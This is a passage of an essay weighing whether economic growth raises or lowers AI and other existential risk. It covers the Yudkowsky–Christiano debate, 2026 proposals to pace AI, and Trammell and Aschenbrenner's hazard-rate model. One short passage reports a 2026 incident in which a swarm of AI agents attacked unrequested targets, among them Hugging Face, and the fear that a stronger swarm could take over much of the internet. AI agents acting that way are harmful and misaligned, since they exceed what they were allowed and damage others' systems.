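| The future depends mainly on whether AI is friendly | At most 1/2 | 5:1 to 10:1 in favour |
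| This will happen quite soon, and relevant work has begun | At most 1/2 | Not relevant |
| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | At most 1/2 | 2:1 to 4:1, jointly with the next |
| That theory is hard mainly because the work is serial | At most 1/2 | See above |
| A 1 percent boost to the economy this year makes AI work noticeably more parallel | At most 1/2 | 10:1 or better that a richer world has more AI researchers |

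Christiano put the probability that all five are true below 1 percent. Even if they were, he guessed that a 1 percent boost lasting one year would make the future only 0.002 percent worse, which falls to 0.00002 percent after multiplying by 1 percent for the chance that all five hold. Almost any other effect of growth would be larger, and he thought the benefit from a lower risk of war alone would be several orders of magnitude larger.

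Yudkowsky answered that almost anything looks improbable if one breaks it into enough steps. Multiplying the probabilities of everything that supposedly had to go right for the Moon landing would give a figure near zero, because the list would include unnecessary steps and leave out other ways of getting there. He thought Christiano's third and fourth conditions counted one claim twice. He dismissed the second condition because even eighty years would not have been enough to reassure him. Multiplying his remaining probabilities gives about 50 to 66 percent, at least fifty times Christiano's figure.

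Yudkowsky seems right that the third and fourth conditions overlap. But merging them doesn't answer Christiano's point about size, and a small harm can easily be outweighed. Christiano argued that growth speeds up whatever people are trying to do, including education, science and better government. It speeds up wars and accidents less, and doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters. As long as people are mostly trying to do good things, the total effect should be good. Yudkowsky conceded that the many other effects of growth were the main weakness in his position, but asked for at least one concrete case in which they would help with AI.

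Christiano suggested that somebody might have to decide whether to run a dangerous AI or wait, and that people in a better educated world with fewer pressing crises would be more likely to wait. Yudkowsky replied that this decision comes at the same level of science however fast the world grows, and that a faster-growing world has had less time to think by then. He proposed asking instead whether the world would have been better prepared for AI if it had reached its 2013 level of development ten years sooner, in 2003. That is the right question to ask about growth, though it is much harder to answer than whether a rich world is wiser than a poor one.

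Christiano also attacked the claim about parallel work directly. If a dam's safety depends on understanding it before anyone builds it, it would be odd to conclude that hiring more engineers makes this understanding less likely because one of them might stumble on a crude way to build the dam first. The comparison is good if construction waits for the engineers who study safety, but weaker if rival firms are free to start building as soon as they can, which is how Yudkowsky pictured AI.

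Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more fundamentally about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else, in which case only the safety research finished beforehand would matter. Christiano gave this a fairly small probability. If AI improves more gradually, people can study dangerous systems as they appear, and the general competence of governments and companies matters much more. They did not resolve this disagreement, and each thought the other's way of reasoning would have done badly at predicting the past.

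### More researchers or more productive ones

In the worked example, growth doubled the number of researchers. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, pointed out that growth in output per person doesn't do this. If the population stays the same, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one person can do in sequence what would have taken several, without having to train a successor from scratch. Growth should therefore make research less parallel, which helps the project that depends on a long chain of thought.

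Under Grace's assumption, the number of researchers in the example stays the same and everyone works faster. If they work twice as fast, unfriendly AI takes 10 years and friendly AI takes 9. The safety team still finishes first, but its lead shrinks from two years to one. Grace compared growth to slowing down time, because people can do more in each year. She suspected that people who see it as speeding time up imagine everyone else getting faster and forget that they would too.

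She allowed for one exception, which was that growth might speed up many activities without improving people's ability to think and prepare. She did not find this obvious and said it would be a different argument anyway.

Yudkowsky probably needs this argument. Suppose a self-driving car gives a safety researcher a ninth working hour each day. The chain of insights then takes 16 years instead of 18. If faster computers meanwhile let the builders get twice as much done, they finish in 10 years, six years before the safety team. Growth has also come with a large rise in the number of scientists, as Yudkowsky assumes when he compares the two forty-year periods. Grace's objection is strongest where growth provides better tools for thinking, and AI systems that help with research may be such tools. For the objection to hold, they would have to help safety researchers about as much as they help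 everyone else in AI.

### Whether the economy is the right thing to look at

Other readers doubted that economic growth had much effect on the risk, because foundational research is such a small part of world output that almost any other influence on it, such as a new cold war, could matter more. One reader noted that Peter Thiel, who believes that technology in general has stagnated, makes an exception for computers. The slow growth that Yudkowsky welcomed might therefore have done little to slow the industry that worried him.

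Yudkowsky essentially replied that he was asking only about the direction of the effect. Other things being equal, a richer world has more AI researchers, even if they are a tiny part of the economy. That is fair, but the weaker the link, the more easily other effects of growth can outweigh it.

Another objection is that growth could help safety even if it raised funding for chip research and friendly AI research by the same percentage. Chip research was already saturated with money in 2013 and had probably used up its easy gains, while friendly AI research had hardly any money. An extra dollar might therefore do far more for safety than for chips. This would hold only if friendly AI research was less serial than Yudkowsky believed.

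Where growth happens also matters. One commenter observed that growth in the poorest countries contributes almost nothing to AI research and lets more people live good lives. Someone who fully accepted Yudkowsky's argument could still support growth in those countries.

### Wei Dai's version

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent participant in these debates, thought slow growth was safer for a reason that does not depend on serial work. He assumed that friendly AI is harder to build than unfriendly AI and receives less effort. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while friendly AI takes 2,000 and gets 1. Unfriendly AI then arrives in 100 years if the economy doesn't grow, but in about 35 if the economy and both kinds of work grow at 5 percent a year.

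On these numbers, the safety team has done about 100 of its 2,000 units when the deadline comes, whether the economy grows or not. Growth alone does not change which side finishes first, because the ratio of effort stays at ten to one. But Dai's stagnant world has about 65 more years in which something could change that ratio. He thought growth might make such a change more likely in any given year, but not by enough to make up for the lost time.

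A reply suggested one possible change, that the movement of people concerned about AI was growing faster than the economy for reasons unrelated to economic growth. Suppose safety effort starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 10 percent a year regardless of the economy. Its total reaches 2,000 units in year 56, which is decades early in the stagnant world but about twenty years too late in the growing one. If the economy's 5 percent growth compounds with this, safety effort grows by 15.5 percent a year and reaches the total in year 40, still a few years late. It would have to grow by about 17 percent a year to tie.

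Much therefore depends on how strongly economic growth speeds up the growth of the safety field. Another commenter called this the best argument that growth might be bad, but said he did not know how anyone could measure the effect. Economic growth probably helps the field somewhat, since rich societies have more people with time for distant problems.

Dai also disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether goal transfer or stable self-improvement was the harder problem. He thought goal transfer was the more philosophical of the two, and that humanity had plenty of technical talent to recruit but much less philosophical talent. More time would help with this shortage only if somebody used it to find or train philosophers. By the end of the debate, both he and Yudkowsky said they were less certain that slow growth was good news.

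### Which premises have aged

Christiano's doubt that all this would happen "quite soon" now looks like the weakest of his five. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

The premise about computing power has also held up well. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, and that this was a key driver of recent breakthroughs. Doubling every six months over that period multiplies computing power more than 200 million times. Because computing power costs money, investment in it is a more direct route to AI progress than hiring alone.

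Yudkowsky did not foresee how much AI would come to depend on computing power. In his longer 2013 report, he expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", though he could not rule out a large organisation running its project on huge amounts of hardware from the start. Computing power also does not explain all of AI's progress. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, a summary of a talk on how quickly AI might advance, attributes about half of the progress over five years to better software, though it calls this figure a guess.

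The premise about safety research has held up less well. Much safety research is now experimental and uses models that companies have already built. Amodei thinks this changes the value of delay. A pause in 2023 made little sense to him because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong.

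If he is right, some years of research are more useful than others, whereas in the 2013 argument they were more or less interchangeable. Suppose researchers learn 1 unit a year before capable models exist and 10 units a year afterwards. With 20 years before the models and 2 years after, they learn 40 units by the deadline. Another 20 years before the models would raise the total to 60, but so would another 2 years after. A slower economy spreads the delay over the whole period, so most of it comes before the models exist, when it helps least. This weakens the case for slow growth in general and strengthens the case for slowing AI at a late stage.

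Experiments are also easier than proofs to divide among teams, since many teams can test the same model in different ways. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and what researchers learn from one model may not hold for the next. Some safety research must therefore still be done in sequence, and how long it takes now depends partly on how quickly companies release new models.

### Slowing AI instead of the economy

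Most people who now want more time propose slowing AI itself. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. This is much more drastic than anything Yudkowsky suggested in 2013, but it would affect the rest of the economy less, since farms, hospitals and most factories could keep growing. The world would forgo whatever growth superintelligence would have brought.

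Amodei wants something milder. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve safety. He gives two reasons for acting now. The first is how quickly AI has begun to improve AI. The second is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. The attack caused little damage, but Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

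His plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies and check their safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of AI development. Governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants the extra time for, including more testing and better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He also insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime.

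Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and to make economies grow much faster, and he wants to reach those benefits a little later and more safely. He knows the models well, but his estimate of how much a year or two would help is a judgment, and he runs a company that sells them. When Anthropic earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down.

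The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

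In the follow-up essay that Lifland discusses, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He suggests instead a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland likes the idea but reports modelling in which it causes little delay. Even if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by only about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle values from very wide ranges, but they are well short of a year or two.

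All of these proposals keep Yudkowsky's belief that safety needs more time but drop his concern with the growth rate. They also call for slowing AI deliberately, which he had avoided. Unlike a recession, which would slow AI without anyone's consent, a deliberate slowdown works only if rival companies and countries accept it.

### The post-growth argument

O'Neill and colleagues are post-growth economists, who think that rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal and aim for human wellbeing within environmental limits. They argue that AI would be much more dangerous if people developed it in an economy devoted to endless growth.

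O'Neill and colleagues argue that competition for profit and market share rewards AI companies for speed and gives them reasons to neglect safety. They would turn the main laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or have governments develop AI together in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They would also favour AI tools that help people solve particular problems over agents that make decisions for them.

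The other part is about the AI's own goals. They say that a society that pursues unlimited growth will train its machines to do the same, and that a superintelligent machine might then treat people as more material for expansion. They recommend "satisficing", or meeting several separate needs well enough without pushing any single aim to an extreme. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", in which everyone has enough and the economy stays within the planet's limits. They find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI with this aim than from one that maximises GDP.

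The point about incentives is the stronger of the two, because it doesn't depend on how AI systems acquire goals. But the profit motive is not the only cause of races to develop a technology. Governments built nuclear weapons as fast as they could for reasons that had little to do with GDP, and public ownership of AI laboratories would not remove those reasons. International ownership might remove them if every important country joined.

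The point about goals depends on an AI taking on the aims of the society that builds it. The usual fear about unfriendly AI is that its builders will fail to give it the goals they intend, which could happen as easily with moderate goals as with greedy ones. A list of needs can also leave something out, as in Growiec and Prettner's case of an AI that provides everything except one good that people cannot live without. Satisficing would still help in some cases, because an AI that stops when it has done enough has less reason to seize everything.

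Of the proposals, limits on resources would slow AI most directly. O'Neill and colleagues suggest capping data centres' energy use or setting "compute budgets", mainly to protect the environment. If computing power has driven AI progress as strongly as they report, such limits would also delay dangerous systems, provided that companies could not build their data centres elsewhere. A government could adopt such limits without giving up growth in the rest of the economy.

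O'Neill and colleagues offer no model or estimate of how much safer a post-growth economy would be. They blame the pursuit of growth, whereas Yudkowsky thought that low growth itself would gain time. Their claim therefore doesn't imply that a slump would help, since a country that pursued growth and failed would still have the same competing companies, perhaps under even more pressure to cut corners.

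## The case that faster growth lowers the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with dangers that already exist, whereas Yudkowsky placed the danger in the future, so anything that postponed it looked like a gain. If nuclear weapons or engineered viruses could end civilisation this year, they could also do so in each extra year spent at the present level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological growth usually improves humanity's chance of surviving in the long run, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

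### Passing quickly through a dangerous stage

In the simplest version of their model, the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A. Each value of A covers everything people know how to do at that point, from engineering a virus to making a vaccine against it. If a period's inventions are dangerous on balance, the hazard rate is higher at the end of the period than at the beginning. In this version, the hazard rate never reaches zero and technology always advances.

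The cumulative risk H, which leaves a probability e^(−H) of surviving forever, is then

H = ∫ δ(A) dt

One can also add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year. Think of technology as a road through dangerous country. The risk on each stretch is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time spent on it, and that time is the length of the stretch divided by the speed of travel. Writing dA/dt for the speed gives

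H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Speed appears only in the denominator, so going twice as fast along a stretch halves the risk there.

For example, suppose a dangerous stage runs from A = 100 to A = 200, with a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year throughout. If A rises by 1 a year, the stage lasts 100 years and H is 0.2, which makes the probability of catastrophe 18 percent. If A rises by 2 a year, the stage lasts 50 years, H is 0.1 and the probability is 9.5 percent.

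As in the earlier two-stage example, the faster world can be more dangerous in a given year and still be more likely to survive. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that people who care mainly about the near future have a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people who care about the distant future worry most about speed.

Faster growth lowers the risk this way only if the gain in technology lasts. A boom that raises technology for ten years and then fades doesn't get the world through its development any sooner. It only changes the hazard rate during those ten years, and if more advanced technology is more dangerous at that point, the boom raises the risk.

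A temporary acceleration also helps only if H is finite, since otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration can't make a certain catastrophe more likely, so in their model it either lowers the probability of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged. But acceleration could still make a certain catastrophe come sooner, which would be worse for the people who would have lived in the meantime.

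Permanently faster growth can do more, because it can turn a certain catastrophe into an avoidable one. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a year today and halves whenever A doubles. If A grows by 2 percent a year, H comes to 0.5 over the whole future, and the probability of catastrophe is 39 percent. At 4 percent growth it is 22 percent. Now suppose A rises each year by a fixed amount, equal to 2 percent of today's level, so its growth rate declines. The hazard rate still falls forever, but so slowly that H passes 1.5 after a thousand years and keeps rising without limit, which makes catastrophe certain eventually.

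### Why standing still isn't safe

If technology stops advancing, the hazard rate stays constant, and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. At 0.2 percent a year, the probability of a catastrophe is 18 percent after one century, 63 percent after five and 86 percent after ten.

Going back to an earlier, safer level of technology wouldn't solve the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation of the past century again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

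Aschenbrenner put the conclusion more boldly for a general audience in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

Even if the economy stagnates, however, a catastrophe may take a very long time to arrive. At a constant hazard rate, the average wait is 1 divided by the rate, which is 500 years at 0.2 percent a year and 10,000 years at 1 percent a century. Someone who cares only about the next few generations could reasonably prefer stagnation at a low hazard rate to growth through a dangerous stage. The case against stagnation therefore depends on how dangerous the world already is and how far ahead one looks.

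### Why richer people buy more safety

The simple model doesn't explain why the hazard rate should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, the only advice that follows from the model is to hurry and hope that the trend reverses. They therefore add an economic reason to expect a reversal. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them, while staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more.

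Their numbers illustrate the size of this wealth effect. They assume that a year of life is worth about four times a person's annual consumption today. Under their other assumptions, someone twice as rich would value it at about 6.5 times their own annual consumption, and someone four times as rich at about 10 times. So a richer person would give up a larger share of income to avoid the same small chance of death.

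In this fuller model, A is the most that people could consume with the technology they have. They actually consume a share x of it, which lies between 0 and 1, and sacrifice the rest for safety. They might ban a profitable but risky way of making something, or pay for a service such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

The exponent α is positive, so better technology makes the world more dangerous if people do nothing about it. The exponent β measures how much their restraint helps. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A while x stays the same doubles the hazard rate. If people instead keep consumption at its old level and spend the entire gain on safety, x halves, which by itself would divide the hazard rate by four. Combined with the doubling from A, this leaves the hazard rate at half its original level.

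New wealth can buy safety in this way if β is greater than α. Otherwise, the hazard rate can fall toward zero only if consumption does too, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

They then suppose that a single planner chooses x for the whole world to maximise wellbeing over time, giving less weight to later years. While the world is poor, the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later, safety becomes worth some sacrifice and the hazard rate starts to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a term they often use for pollution, which can get worse as a country industrialises and then better once its people can afford to clean up.

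Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The value of one more dollar is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that when β is greater than α, the world has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1.

To see why, consider a 1 percent increase in consumption. Once the planner has started paying for safety, the benefit of that increase must exactly match the cost of the extra risk it brings, or the planner would choose a different x. This means that

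C^(1−γ) = β × hazard × value of the future

If γ is greater than 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get, so the value of the future levels off. The left side keeps shrinking as consumption grows, and the hazard rate has to shrink with it. With γ = 1.5, making people four times as rich eventually halves the hazard rate. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/time, just too slowly to keep H finite. If γ is below 1, people remain so eager for more consumption that the hazard rate settles at a level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from other economic research, so they think the favourable case, with γ above 1, is the realistic one.

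The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have all suggested that humanity is living through a time of perils. The model offers an economic explanation, which is that people can already destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to make large sacrifices to prevent it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see this as a reason to get through the period quickly, although many people take the idea of a time of perils as a reason to slow down.

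Faster growth can lower the risk even before it makes anyone richer. If people expect it, the future is worth more to them, so the planner sacrifices more now to protect that future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a permanent rise in wealth affects safety policy much as greater patience does, so growth can make the world safer even if the planner doesn't care much about the distant future.

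### How large the effect is

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate the model, starting in about 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and assuming that technology grows by 2 percent a year. In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks at just under 0.2 percent around the middle of this century. The probability of surviving forever, from today onward, is about 65 percent.

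They then suppose that the world's technology suddenly advances by ten years. The hazard rate immediately rises by about a fifth, but the probability of survival increases by about 0.7 percentage points. That gain is worth having with billions of lives at stake, but it requires a 22 percent jump in technology worldwide. They chose some of the parameters to make the graph easy to read, so neither 65 percent nor 0.7 points is a forecast.

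After the peak, the hazard rate declines slowly. With these parameters, it eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, which halves it about every 170 years. Meanwhile, x falls by 1.2 percent a year. People still get richer, because technology grows faster than x falls, but over the centuries they come to spend on safety nearly everything they could have consumed. A real society might not accept this, even if each further sacrifice was worthwhile.

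Growth can also be too slow in this model even if it never stops. If technology grew in proportion to a fixed power of time, its percentage growth rate would gradually fall toward zero. With the simulation's parameters, the world would have a chance of lasting only if that power were greater than five.

If ten years of progress adds less than a percentage point, spending directly on safety may be more effective than speeding up growth. Benjamin Todd raised this possibility when Aschenbrenner published the first draft. Aschenbrenner replied that he did not know which was more effective. He thought that some safety spending might have only a temporary effect, whereas one year of slightly faster growth leaves people permanently richer, and so willing to pay more for safety.

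### How the claim has changed since 2019

The argument began with *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a draft that Aschenbrenner, posting as leopold (2019), wrote as a summer fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In its model, scientists and workers could produce either consumption goods or safety. Population growth drove the economy, and the danger grew with the total output of consumption goods. With moderate parameters, the risk rose and then fell, and even a short stagnation could do lasting harm to humanity's prospects. But if the danger grew much faster than output and research quickly became harder, a catastrophe might be unavoidable.

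*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that draft's reasoning. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous, but the world takes fewer years to become rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

Trammell supervised the draft and later rebuilt the model with Aschenbrenner. In the 2024 version, the danger comes from the level of technology instead of the quantity of goods, and population growth no longer matters. The advantage of passing quickly through dangerous stages no longer depends on any assumption about how people respond to risk. They also considered step risk, where the effect of speed is ambiguous. They concluded that acceleration lowers the chance of catastrophe unless policy fails badly enough or speed itself adds enough danger.

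In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead consider what rate of technological growth would minimize the risk, and say it is typically positive and possibly high. Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and the chance of survival. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, quotes their explanation of why there can be an upper limit. If several risky experiments are more dangerous when they happen at the same time, faster growth increases the step risk, and beyond some speed this outweighs the benefit.

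The 2025 claim is therefore more cautious than it may sound. The abstract of the 2024 version said that acceleration typically makes a catastrophe less likely, whereas the new one allows that growth can be too fast. Any state risk is enough to make the safest growth rate positive, but a positive rate could be as low as 0.1 percent a year. The claim that the safest rate "may easily be high" is stronger, but it leaves open whether the world economy, or AI in particular, is now moving faster or slower than would be safest.

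Some commentators have drawn much broader conclusions. 2PM tells executives to express caution "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking." *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article about the 2024 version, ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes their model world safer. Their main result is also about all technology accelerating together, so it doesn't apply if AI speeds up and the technologies that protect people from it do not.

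### One planner or many rivals

Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, objected that assuming a single planner "is assuming away approximately all of the problem", in a passage a reader quoted under leopold's post. A planner acting for the whole world would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. After the SARS outbreak, it would have bought enough protective equipment and disease surveillance to stop Covid-19. No company or country would take risks with AI to keep a rival from getting there first.

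A government that reduces a global risk pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, since most of the people it protects live elsewhere. Its leaders also think about their own careers and terms of office. Shulman argued that if the world solved these problems, it could have high consumption and very little existential risk. If it doesn't solve them, getting richer may not help much, because countries at any level of wealth will spend money on dangerous weapons if the alternative is being conquered.

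In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result. They cite Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* for the view that actual policy is far from the best available. But they think slower growth would lower the risk only if the policy failure were both severe and lasting. As long as societies eventually pay for safety as they get richer, faster growth means they do so sooner. Faster growth also reduces the time spent at each dangerous level, and that benefit doesn't depend on a planner.

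How well this answers Shulman depends on the kind of failure. Suppose governments count only a tenth of the harm a catastrophe would do, because they ignore everyone outside their borders. In a rough calculation with the simulation's parameters, the danger then peaks about 80 years later and the probability of survival drops from 65 percent to about 10 percent. But the hazard rate still falls eventually, and faster growth still helps.

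Rivalry between governments is a harder problem for the model. Governments that ignore foreigners' interests spend too little on safety, but governments that fear each other also spend on things that make the world more dangerous. As they get richer, they can afford more of these things. If dangerous spending grows as fast as safety spending, the hazard rate may never start to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reply would then fail, because it assumes that growth eventually makes the world safer.

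### Technology or consumption

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but does not find it convincing. According to *Summary*, an account of one of his papers, he objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks more plausibly come from advances in technology. If so, people won't necessarily become safer by wanting to consume less.

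Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their newer model answers this criticism. The danger now comes from technology and keeps growing unless people take precautions. But taking precautions still means giving up consumption, and β still has to be greater than α. Treating precautions as lost consumption seems reasonable for a dangerous factory, which a government can close if it is willing to lose the goods.

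It seems less reasonable for dangerous knowledge. Alex HT, a commenter defending the 2019 model, made a similar point about AI. Once people know how to build a sufficiently advanced system, he wrote, the damage might be done, and it might not matter whether there were a hundred such systems or only one. A world that gave up nearly all the benefits of AI would then still face most of the danger if anyone ran a copy. In the model, such a technology would have a low β, and if β fell to α or below, no amount of wealth would make the world safe.

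### Whether halting growth would remove most of the danger

Issa Rice, another commenter on the 2019 draft, doubted that a stagnant world would be very dangerous. He started from Ord's estimate that human-made risks have about a 19 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, with much of that chance coming from AI that nobody has built yet. Rice left out unfriendly AI and unforeseen technologies and reduced the figure for engineered pandemics, which lowered the total to between 0.3 and 4 percent. He called this a naive analysis, since a halt to growth would change many other things.

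Trammell replied that Ord's figure, which he rounded to 20 percent, covers the whole century and comes mostly from technologies that Ord expects to appear later in it, so the hazard rate today is much lower. He gave the example of a rate of 1 percent a century, with four fifths of it coming from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. Stopping growth would then reduce the rate from 1 percent to 0.8 percent a century, not from 20 percent to 1 percent.

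Trammell and Rice can both be right, because they made different comparisons. Trammell compared the hazard rate just before a halt with the rate just after it. Rice compared a century of growth with a century without it. On Trammell's own numbers, the risk over that century is about 20 percent with growth and 0.8 percent without it. The stagnant world would take about 2,800 years to build up a 20 percent risk. Trammell's case against a permanent halt depends on what happens later, when the growing world may have become safe but the stagnant one would still face a 0.8 percent risk every century.

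His numbers are a much weaker argument against a temporary pause. A fifty-year pause, at 0.8 percent a century, would add a risk of about 0.4 percent. If the dangerous period afterwards still carried a 20 percent risk, the pause would have raised the total risk slightly. But if people used the fifty years to reduce that 20 percent by a third of a percentage point, the total risk would be no higher than without the pause.

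The simplest version of the model rules this out by assuming that the hazard rate at each level of technology is the same no matter when the world reaches it. It also doesn't allow for a halt in which safety work continues. Rice expected the danger to fade once people stopped inventing new dangerous technologies. Alex HT suspected that Rice was imagining a world where safety research continued while everything else stopped. Such a world could well become safer, but it would not be stagnant in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's sense.

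### If AI arrives within decades

Rice also asked why the graphs in the 2019 draft covered hundreds of years when most people who worry about AI expect the outcome within 20 to 100 years. He noticed that over the first century alone, the faster-growing world seemed to face more risk. Alex HT conceded that if AI arrives in the next 50 to 100 years, the later benefits of growth "never materialise."

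Faster growth might do little to reduce the risk before a dangerous AI arrives. Suppose such an AI will arrive in ten years whatever happens in the rest of the economy. If growth is 3 percent a year instead of 2, the world will be about 10 percent richer by then. In the simulation, being 10 percent richer after the peak of the curve lowers the hazard rate by only about 2 percent of its value. But the present falls before the peak in the simulation, when people don't yet pay for safety, so the same increase in wealth raises the hazard rate by about 10 percent.

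If faster growth also brings AI sooner, people may be no richer when it arrives. In the model, the planner's choice of x depends on the level of technology and the value of the future, not on the date. A fast-growing world and a slow-growing one have the same wealth to spend on safety when they reach the same AI, unless the rest of the economy has grown faster than AI has improved. The fast-growing world will still have spent less time facing other dangers, and its people may take more care because they expect a better future.

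One reply is that advanced AI could make the economy grow so fast that the whole curve fits into a few decades. Alex HT thought early AI and very fast growth would probably coincide. If all technology advanced ten times as fast from now on, the simulation's cumulative risk would fall from about 0.43 to 0.043 or less, and the chance of survival would rise from 65 percent to at least 96 percent.

This result is hard to believe. The model assumes that policy adjusts instantly, so laws and safety measures that would have taken 25 years to develop appear in two and a half. It also leaves out any danger from the advances themselves. Rice had noticed the same omission in the 2019 version, in which a world that jumped straight to the end of growth would almost certainly survive. He thought the jump itself would be very dangerous.

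He compared the question to whether to walk or run through the rain. If the rain is falling, a runner stays drier by spending less time in it. But if the drops hang motionless in the air, a person gets equally wet walking or running.

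## The case that growth changes the date of the danger more than its size

Step risks, which come with each new advance however long it takes, are like the motionless raindrops in Rice's comparison. If most of the danger from technology is of this kind, faster growth brings the same dangers sooner. It also brings the remedies sooner, because the research that makes it easier to engineer a virus also makes it easier to design a vaccine. Doubling the speed of growth would then fit the same events into half the time, and the chance of catastrophe would hardly change.

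Someone who holds this view can agree with Yudkowsky that growth brings the danger closer, and with Trammell and Aschenbrenner that it brings safety closer. They only doubt that the growth rate has much effect on whether humanity survives.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or both good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far by luck rather than care.

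In his main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If bombs had been easy to make, secrecy would probably have failed, because other physicists would have worked out the method too.

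Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world has much stronger policing or global government by then. He counts the death of 15 percent of the world's population as devastation, so devastation need not be an existential catastrophe. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

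If the balls in Bostrom's urn come out in a fixed order and the thousandth is black, drawing twice as fast only brings the disaster forward. Only stopping before the thousandth ball would prevent it. But Bostrom also allows for dangers that end when somebody invents an affordable protection. A world that draws twice as fast spends half as long waiting for that protection, which is the state-risk argument for speed again. If the harm comes at the moment of the draw, or if no protection exists, the urn supports the view that growth changes only the date.

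### Jones's game of Russian roulette

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2010) used his Russian roulette model to ask whether a society should keep playing forever or eventually decide it is rich enough to stop.

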